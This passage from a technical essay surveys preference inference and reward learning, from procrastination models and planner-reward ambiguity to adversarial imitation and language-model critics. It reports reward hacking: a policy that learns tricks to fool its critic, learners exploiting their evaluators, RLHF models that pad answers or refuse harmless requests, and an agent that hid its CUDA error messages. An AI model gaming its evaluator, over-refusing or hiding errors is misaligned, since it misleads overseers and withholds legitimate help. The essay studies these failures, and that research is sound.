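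Alice might also have good reasons to wait. Suppose she loses 0.5 points by working on a good day and 2 by working on a bad one. Each day has a one in ten chance of being good, and she learns which kind it is that morning. Working on a bad day gains her a net 0.5 points, while waiting one more day gains her at least 0.65 on average, so she should wait on a bad day unless it is the last day. Even if she makes no mistakes, she will still be waiting on the ninth morning 43% of the time. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, also allow that procrastination can come from either good reasons or mistakes.

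### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built biases of this kind into a program that infers what people want. Its model person is noisily rational, but the expected value of an action a in state s, seen from d steps away, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the reward for the action itself, and a′ is the next action the person *expects* to take. A naive person expects to choose a′ with the same discounted values she has now. A sophisticated person knows that when the moment comes, she will choose as if d were 0.

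In one example, a person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. A naive walker who prefers the café takes the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program works backwards from the walks, weighing combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise by how well they explain the routes and stops.

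In one test, the same person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise. When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% said the walker preferred the café.

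The agreement is encouraging but weak. The margin of error on the 54% includes an even split, and the comparison is with other people's guesses about an imaginary walker whose real wishes nobody could check. The guesses also depended on what the judges knew. Those who had seen two earlier trips to the café, and knew that the walker knew the town, favoured temptation as the explanation. Those without that background more often suggested that the walker hadn't known about a nearer doughnut shop or liked the other one better.

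### Misreading what a person can do, knows and plans

A program can misjudge Alice's goals even if it models her impatience correctly. Steinhardt and Evans describe errors about a person's possible actions, information and long-term plans. The driver who avoided the roadworks seemed to like scenery because of an error about the driver's possible actions. A program can make the other two errors about Alice. If she believes that the deadline is a month away, her waiting reveals little about how much she cares. If she spends eight days reading novels because the paper is about novels, her apparent leisure is part of the work.

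Their own examples are similar. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the program infers that they like walking. In another, someone keeps forgetting a password, and the program infers that they like resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action can involve a judgement about values. If a pilot in a video hits back at an attacker by reflex, the program has to treat the blow either as a choice that reveals what the pilot wants or as something that just happened.

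Better prediction doesn't reliably correct these errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. The correct model, in which the person is working toward the goal, could predict every day, but small errors in its details may bring its accuracy below 99%.

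The cloning loss gives the correct explanation a somewhat better chance. If the wrong explanation gives each boring day a probability of 0.99 and the last day 0.01, its total loss is 5.6. The correct one does better only if it gives each day's action a probability above about 0.946, which is hard for a model that has to get a hundred-day plan right. If the program learns the wrong explanation, the error shows up when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the program predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

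### Pairs of planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why adding more biases to the model and collecting more data, as these examples suggest, can't be enough. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They generously assume that the program already knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person will do in every state.

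Any reward can then be part of an explanation, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Here are some of the pairs that explain Alice's nine days.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | 2.5 for the paper, −1 for the work | She wants the paper and procrastinates |
| Always takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wanted exactly the days she had |
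| Always takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She disliked every choice she made |
| Ignores the reward and outputs her behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Reverses the reward's sign, then discounts as in the top row | −2.5 for the paper, 1 for the work | She dreads having the paper and plans against her own wishes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs *degenerate* because one half of each pair contains all of Alice's behaviour. All five pairs make the same predictions, so watching Alice for longer can't separate them. Rewiring helped in the two-button example because the program could assume that the person would also plan sensibly under the new wiring. Without an assumption about the planner, rewiring only adds more behaviour to explain.

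The learner's loss could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, including that one.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit, a scientist normally chooses the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and compare the pairs by this length.

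1. Take the shortest program that specifies any pair explaining Alice's behaviour. One more instruction, to run the planner on the reward, turns it into a program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few further instructions turn a program for her behaviour into a degenerate pair. In the second row of the table they amount to "give 1 point for whatever this program does, and take the action with the most points".
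3. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest possible pair by at most the length of those extra instructions.
4. Two minus signs turn the true pair into the reversed one, so these two have almost the same length.

If the shortest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, the degenerate pairs are at most 200 bits longer than the shortest one.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write down, and the simplest pair would then be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which applying a planner, reversing a sign and picking the largest of several numbers are all short operations, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language,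 but a language that made the true pair short would probably need the answer built into it.

The four steps don't settle whether the true pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. The true pair has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures, between people and in the same person from day to day, so a particular set of judgements contains information that the behaviour doesn't. If the true pair needed 10,000 extra bits for all this, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for every added bit would practically rule it out. If the conjecture is false, simplicity produces a tie that still includes the reversed pair.

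Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If we count running time as well as length, the planner that ignores its reward is still among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but still allows a degenerate pair that uses one trick in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### Unlimited data and no standard of error

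Christiano had made the case less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered it wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

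He argues that although a more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of a person only enables the learner to do what the person would do. To do better than Alice, the learner needs a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes. He doubts that specifying how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than fully modelling human behaviour. A principled search for what the brain optimises might only lead to reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants.

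He accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave more or less rationally. He is concerned about tasks such as designing a city or running a company, and about systems that are supposed to outperform the people they learned from.

### What could break the tie

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since a few such assumptions might be enough to make the rest learnable from data. The idea that humans are noisily rational is itself a normative assumption, though a crude one.

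If someone asks Alice the day before to commit to a date, writing on day one is worth 0.33 to her and writing on day two is worth 0.29, so she chooses day one. The next morning she would choose day two. A simple love of leisure wouldn't explain this change in her preferences. But the program still needs a rule for treating her earlier choice as what she wants and the later one as a lapse. Steinhardt and Evans mention the common proposal to trust choices that people make after more thought, advice or experience, but say that it remains hard to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

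Their example of a smoker, Bob, shows why even knowing what people would do in other circumstances may not be enough to tell goals from mistakes. Bob would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment for the habit existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but people who know something about addiction doubt it and think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes.

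Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about his manner could tell which goal she had, provided they knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented his manner. But few developers can record a demonstrator's reasoning.

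In narrow enough settings, weak assumptions about rationality are enough to infer a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the observer wants to learn how the person trades off two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20% considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. The doctor's decisions reveal this threshold only if some patients are neither clearly ill nor clearly well. The paper proves that such uncertain cases can reveal a person's exact preferences even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

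### Learning the biases along with the rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned optimally. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. Another looked only a few steps ahead, and the last two had too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

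A neural network designed for planning served as the planner. One method trained it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The other method had no known rewards. It assumed that people are close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by planning for it, as a percentage of the maximum. The results below are averaged over the six kinds of demonstrator.

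| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming a noisily rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starting near optimal and learned with the rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assuming a near-optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

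Learning the planner was safer than choosing the wrong assumption. But for demonstrators without noise, the exact algorithm did best, even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of planning with a network outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That is true in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column the learned planners did far better than the exact algorithm. The biases in these grids may also have been too mild to matter much. As Shah and colleagues point out, a biased demonstrator who still ends up on the best square shows the learner where that square is, which is most of what the learner needs.

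When the program learned the planner and rewards together from a random start, without assuming that people are close to optimal, the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do in rearranged grids. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, while the exact algorithm predicted 26% but found rewards that earned 98%. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The program found a planner and a reward that together predicted behavior well, but the reward wasn't the demonstrator's.

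### How wrong the human model can be

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

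In the worst case, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence between the model and a person's behaviour can produce an error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible (measured as squared distance). Suppose a driver once turned the wheel by 2.137 degrees, and that drivers who care little about comfort are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an angle in a tiny interval around 2.137, but otherwise behave as it predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their behaviour overall. But the recorded angle is now overwhelming evidence that the driver cares little about comfort, and the program misses it because it relies on the model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded data.

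The optimistic answer requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) · E[D(person ‖ model)]

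where D is the divergence at the *true* reward, averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly concave the functions are. With c = 2 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error is at most about 0.1. Reducing the divergence to a quarter halves that.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about planners and rewards, because the conditions exclude the problematic planner-reward pairs. If a planner ignores the reward, the probability it gives each action doesn't depend on θ, so c would be zero. A reversed planner predicts the person's behaviour well with the reversed reward but badly with the true one, so its divergence is large. But a developer would already have to know the true reward to measure that divergence.

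Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases. If the person discounts by 0.98 per step and the model assumes 0.99, with two actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound on the divergence is 200, which is far too loose to be reassuring. In their simulations, however, small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulations used grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, in which the program had to infer the position of the landing pad.

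They also collected landings by ten people and cloned a policy from them to stand in for the true human. As the assumed model moved step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is good evidence that better models help, though researchers studying real human biases have no such direct way to move their model towards the correct one. The program also had to infer only one number, and the theory assumes that the correct human model would identify the reward uniquely.

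Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion in theoretical work published in 2023 and 2024. They worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from a standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Some errors are harmless. For instance, misjudging how noisy a person's behaviour is only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But even a slight error about the discount factor or how the environment works can lead to a large error in the reward.

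For example, suppose Alice is just willing to give up 1 point of leisure today for a thesis that pays off in 100 days. If she discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 a day, the thesis is worth 2.7 points to her. If the factor is 0.98, it is worth 7.5. A program that gets her discount factor wrong by 0.01 can therefore misjudge how much she values the thesis by a factor of nearly three. The optimism of Hong and colleagues seems justified for short tasks and models that are already close, but much less so for long-term plans, where procrastination does the most harm.

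### Mistakes that may be missing information

In medicine, a program that infers goals from treatment records has to determine whether an odd decision was a mistake or a response to something nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two treatments, A for patients with low blood pressure and B for the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records omit it, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong, even though the records fit equally well with doctors who made no mistakes.

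Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors' decisions were close to optimal and ask how much information must be missing for that to be true. Their program first finds the single reward that best explains everyone's treatment. It then keeps this reward fixed and looks for the smallest extra rewards, fitted separately to each patient, that make the remaining decisions look optimal. The total size of these corrections measures how much information may be missing. The program simply adds the corrections to the shared reward, because if it could also multiply them by a large number, it could make them look as small as it liked.

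In simulations where the amount of hidden information was known, the measure rose with that amount, as expected. In navigation tasks, one hidden yes-or-no fact produced corrections of 1.1 or 1.2, and two independent ones produced 2.7. In a simulator of chemotherapy decisions, the corrections grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

They then studied the treatment of low blood pressure using records from MIMIC-IV, a database of real intensive-care stays. Given only the time of each decision, ordinary IRL matched 55% of the clinicians' choices, and the corrections averaged 13.7 in size. Adding measurements that predict little hardly changed these results. Given all 14 recorded clinical variables, IRL matched 63%, and the average size of the corrections fell to 5.6. The corrected model matched about 90% in every case, but the program had fitted each patient's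 corrections to those same decisions, so this figure doesn't show how well the model would predict new ones.

The remaining 5.6 could represent what clinicians saw at the bedside or the mistakes they made. If some doctors gave treatment A out of habit, the method would still attribute their choices to missing information. The figure is a useful warning about a dataset, but it openly depends on a normative assumption that the data can't test. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors would read the same figure as a measure of error.

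### What imitation copies instead

Behaviour cloning avoids this difficulty because it needs only the policy. All five explanations of Alice's nine days predict the same behaviour, so cloning doesn't require choosing between them. The clone learns to wait for eight days and write on the ninth.

A policy cloned from people copies their mistakes. The ten people who played Lunar Lander tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and the policy cloned from them did the same. A clone can avoid some errors by always taking the action to which it assigns the highest probability. If a pilot slips in one landing out of ten, and each time in a different way, the most likely action is the right one. But if nearly every pilot brakes too late, the most likely action is to brake too late, and the clone makes this mistake more consistently than the people did.

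As with the calculator, a copied habit can also harm a less able clone more than it harms Alice. A clone that needs two days to write a paper will miss the deadline if it follows Alice's timetable.

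## Rewards learned from expert answers: the return of the evaluator

A clone copies Alice's mistakes and never gets to practise. A developer might instead use an expert's work to learn how to score work, and then let the learner practise against that score. In 2016, Christiano objected that such a score has the same blind spots as any other evaluator. He considered this the most serious problem with IRL and thought direct supervision was more promising until someone solved it. Researchers have since built many such systems, which provide some evidence about his objection.

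### How adversarial imitation works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known method, usually called GAIL. It repeats three steps.

1. The learner acts, and the program records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. The discriminator, a classifier D(s, a), trains on these recordings and the expert's. Its output is its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner.
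3. The learner takes a small step of reinforcement learning with −ln D(s, a) as its reward, so it earns more for pairs that look like the expert's.

Let ρ(s, a) measure how often the learner visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted, and let ρ_E(s, a) be the same for the expert. Ho and Ermon call this the *occupancy measure*. The best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / (ρ(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

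Suppose a learner spends 10% of its time half a metre off the middle of the road, while the expert spends 0.1% of its time there. D is then 0.99 off centre and 0.47 in the middle, so the learner earns 0.01 per step off centre and 0.75 in the middle. Nobody has shown it how to steer back, but it can learn to by trial and error because steering back increases its reward.

Ho and Ermon also prove that IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, gives a learner with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. With limited data, an exact match is undesirable because the learner would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do in the recordings. GAIL therefore minimises a smoother measure of the difference between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

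Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so the reward no longer favours any action over another. The final discriminator, which GAIL uses only to train the learner, is therefore a poor record of what the expert wanted. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also notes that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to a true reward, although they can still make the learner match the expert.

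### What the learner gains from being scored

Unlike cloning, GAIL scores the states the learner itself reaches, so it can correct drift. Ho and Ermon even claim that compounding error "is not an issue" for IRL, because it ranks whole trajectories. They compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, which was to make a humanoid move around, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every size of dataset. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

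These methods require the learner to practise. GAIL needed about as much practice as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward. A van would need a good simulator to practise in, or it would crash many times. Text is easier. Sun and van der Schaar point out that its environment is fully known, because each new token is added to the text so far. A language model that only writes can therefore practise using only computing time, but one that books flights cannot.

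### A critic that compares answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Their demonstrations are questions with expert answers but no reasoning. Cloning such an expert properly would require adding up the probability of the answer over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical. Cai et al. instead learn a reward, using one language model as both the *policy* and the *critic*.

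1. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, 16 times for each question.
2. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, without being told which is which. It reasons in writing, then picks one or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, in the mathematics tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
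4. A single step of reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

With these rewards, the critic's best strategy is to pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. Once a policy matches the expert, the tie option also gives it a steady reward of 0.6, whereas a forced choice would give it 0 or 1 at random.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third task was writing poetry, for which they used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the model's poem or the original was better.

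| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a verifier | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| Policy and critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The "other methods" included adding model-written reasoning to the expert answers, and rewarding reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. A learned critic clearly beats all of them, and on Countdown its results come close to those from using a program that checks the arithmetic. Some of the gain, though, comes from learning a skill the expert answers don't show, rather than from correcting drift. The critic-trained Countdown model learned to try combinations and discard the bad ones, and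 its score rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% however many tokens it was allowed.

As Christiano's argument would suggest, the policy also learned tricks that fooled the critic. It cycled through them, going back to old ones once the critic had stopped detecting them. Cai and colleagues therefore draw half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all past answers. Without this store, the critic's reward swung wildly after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie. On DeepMath, the smallest model then scored 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for plain fine-tuning. A critic that judged without reasoning first also produced only ties, and the score was 35.9%. Removing the tie option or using separate models for the two roles lowered the score by only two or three points, which could be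 chance given a standard deviation of 1.9.

Even the full critic was lenient, judging about 70% of comparisons to be ties although the policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Some of those ties probably involved wrong answers, each of which gave the policy a reward of 0.6.

### Learning style instead of quality

A critic that learns to recognise the expert may learn only the expert's writing style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this problem. Its critic evaluates the written reasoning as well as the answer, and can score every token of the reasoning.

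Suppose an expert writes 100 solutions, all correct and all in short sentences. The learner also writes 100, of which 50 are correct. Only four of the learner's solutions are in short sentences, two of them correct and two wrong. A correct solution is then twice as likely to come from the expert as from the learner, while a solution in short sentences is 25 times as likely. Short sentences are also much easier to spot than correctness. If the critic's task is to tell the expert from the learner, it will therefore reward short sentences, and the learner will write them.

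Fanconi and colleagues change the labels in two ways. They label a learner's solution good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it doesn't. They also add corrupted copies of the expert's solutions, with a changed number or a flipped sign, for example, and label these bad. In the example, the good pile now has 102 solutions in short sentences (100 by the expert and two by the learner). With one corrupted copy of each expert solution, the bad pile also has 102, so sentence length no longer helps the critic.

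The rest of the training loop resembles GAIL. The critic trains alone for 250 steps. Then, at each of 400 further steps, the learner writes eight solutions per question, the critic updates three times on a mixture of new and recent solutions, and the learner updates once. The reward for a token is ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is now the critic's probability that the reasoning is *good*. The program caps this reward to keep one extreme score from dominating.

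In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agreement rule raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding corrupted solutions barely changed accuracy, but it made the critic better at choosing among finished solutions. Picking the best of 16 by the critic's score beat picking at random by 18 points, up from 8. With both changes, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

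The main experiments tested three models on three sets of questions, covering school mathematics, medicine and a broad range of academic subjects. The learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations, counting the best of three versions of the reward in each. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 70.1% accuracy on GSM8K with fine-tuning. With the learned reward, it reached 85.8% when the critic scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token. Scoring more tokens exposed the learner to more of the critic's errors. In some runs the learned reward kept rising with no lasting gain in accuracy, as would happen if the learner were exploiting its evaluator.

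It is debatable how far this method learns from demonstrations alone. It compares the learner's final answer with the expert's, which in these datasets is nearly always correct, so the comparison amounts to checking whether the learner's answer is correct. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone, with an outside verifier, did better in all nine combinations. A developer who can compare final answers might therefore do better to use that comparison as the reward in training. The learned critic is more useful after training, when the correct answer is unknown. Using its score to choose the best of 16 solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. It can also help find mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in a correct solution, the best critic's score dropped most sharply within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

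### Rewards as readable code

Both critics are neural networks, and nobody can tell what they reward by inspecting them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that even with written justifications, it is hard to extract a stable rule from their critic, which may reward very different answers at different points in training. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward as a Python function.

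The language model receives expert recordings and random ones, and writes a first batch of functions that should give high values to the expert's states. A program measures how well each function separates the expert recordings from the random ones. The language model then revises the better functions, using states they scored wrongly. This continues for many generations. In some tasks, a learner also trains on the best function, and its attempts are added to the examples that should score low.

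In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", learners trained on reward code produced from eight expert recordings per task succeeded every time at finding the red ball among other objects and at opening two doors in order. GAIL succeeded 35% and 37% of the time on these tasks with 2,000 recordings. On a task of opening a matching door, learners trained on the code succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on the true reward. The method also did worse than GAIL on the simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, and it isn't suited to raw camera images.

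A developer can read such a function and notice, for example, that it rewards pressing a button instead of reaching a room. With a neural critic, the developer may not discover the same fault until the learner misbehaves. But readable code can still only test the information in its input.

### What the critic sees

| Method | What the score depends on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | States and actions | How the learner chose its actions |
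| Cai and colleagues | The question and the two final answers | The policy's written reasoning |
| Fanconi and colleagues | The question, the written reasoning and the answer | Whatever the learner didn't write down |
| *GRACE* | The recorded state of the environment | The learner's reasoning, and anything outside that state |

None of the four gives access to the computation that produced the action. Written reasoning comes closest, but a critic that scores it also rewards the learner for making it look like an expert's. A learner that copied its picture could then earn reward by describing how it thought up the composition. Cai and colleagues' policy earns nothing directly for how its reasoning looks, so that reasoning might be more honest and therefore more useful to a separate monitor. This is a guess, since neither group tested it.

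Fanconi and colleagues' labels partly remove the obstacle to showing a discriminator the learner's internals. Their critic's task is to recognise good reasoning, whoever wrote it, so it does no harm if the critic can identify the author. But somebody has to supply a standard of good work that doesn't depend on the author. For school mathematics, the final answer is enough. For an original picture, the developer would need to know which pictures are original, which is the same judgement that people couldn't make when supervising the learner directly.

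### Telling the failures apart

The evaluator gap is only one of several reasons a learned reward can fail. Researchers can identify the cause by changing one thing at a time.

If more demonstrations fix the problem, the learner had too few. When Sapora and colleagues trained GAIL on a simulated walking robot, the average return rose from 790 with 10 expert recordings to 1,982 with 200. If a better critic fixes the problem with the same inputs, the original critic was weak. This was true of the critic that declared only ties. A question and an answer are enough to determine whether the answer is right, and the critic improved once it could reason.

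Neither a larger network nor more pictures drawn by the expert can make up for missing private context. If a copied picture and an original give the critic the same input, any function of that input gives them the same score. The critic can distinguish them only if its input changes.

The successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about Christiano's claim, because nothing relevant is hidden there. Poetry would be a better test, because the policy could earn a high reward with lines memorised from a published poem, and neither the critic nor GPT-5 would detect the copying unless it recognised them. Cai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge how well each poem fitted the prompt and how good it was as literature, so the 25% in the table would include any plagiarism that went unnoticed.

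An evaluator's blind spots can also come in through the expert. Many of today's expert demonstrations come from language models, such as GPT-5's Countdown solutions, and those models were themselves trained on somebody's scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show how much of such a score IRL can recover. They take one response from a model after RLHF and several from the same model before it, and train a network to pick out the first. If RLHF found the best policy for its reward, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the original model, the reward for response y to prompt x must be

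R(x, y) = β ln( π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the ones used in training. Models trained on them were about as good as the RLHF models, winning close to half of all comparisons. The reconstructed rewards also reproduced the originals' flaws. Beigi and colleagues broke them down into features and found some that rewarded spurious qualities, in models that had learned to pad their answers or refuse harmless requests. These features are useful for an audit, and Beigi and colleagues also use them to train the bad habits away. But a developer who used such a model as the expert without correcting it would pass its old evaluator's mistakes on to the new learner.

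On this evidence, Christiano was right that a learned reward is a kind of evaluator. It scores the learner's behaviour, training pushes the learner to exploit its weaknesses, and it can't reward differences that it can't detect. But he seems to have been too pessimistic about how useful it is. A learned reward corrects drift, which cloning can't do, and it doesn't need a human to judge each attempt. It can also compare the attempt with the expert's answer, which an ordinary judge often doesn't have.

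### Scoring worlds instead of transcripts

Christiano's alternative, a reward for possible worlds, changes whose beliefs count. Let U(w) be the value of a world w, including everything relevant about how it came about. An evaluator who sees only a transcript can at best average U over the worlds that may lie behind it, as the human in the CUDA example did. An agent that plans with its own model of the world would instead choose the action a with the highest value of

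Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

where P is what the *agent* expects to follow from the action. H gave the skilful copy 0.765 because it was probably original, but A knows that it would be copying. By its own beliefs the copy is worth 0.1 and its own drawing 0.5, so it draws the picture itself. The private context that H lacked now works in the developer's favour, and A never has to explain anything.

But U can be attached only to an agent whose predictions are separate from its values. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has only learned which outputs score well, and any knowledge about copying is mixed up with that. Christiano hoped that powerful agents might turn out to be designed this way, with predictions and values separate, or that research could make model-based agents good enough to compete.

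Even with such an agent, U has to detect a copied picture in the agent's own representation of the world, which may contain nothing that corresponds closely to "copied". The agent's model also has to represent the world itself. A model trained only to predict what a camera will show might represent little beyond the camera's images, and U would then be scoring appearances again. The developer also still needs data from which to learn U, and expert behaviour leaves it as ambiguous as any other reward.

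A more modest version is possible in a simulator. *GRACE*'s functions for BabyAI take in the complete grid, including which doors are locked, so they are rewards over world states for a very small world. The learner needs no model of its own, since the simulator supplies the true state during training. The same approach would work for the agent that hid its error messages while installing CUDA, because in a simulated computer a reward function could read the errors directly, whatever the log contained. It wouldn't work as well for a picture that A has memorised, because the relevant fact is in A's weights, and the simulator would have to include a readable account of A.
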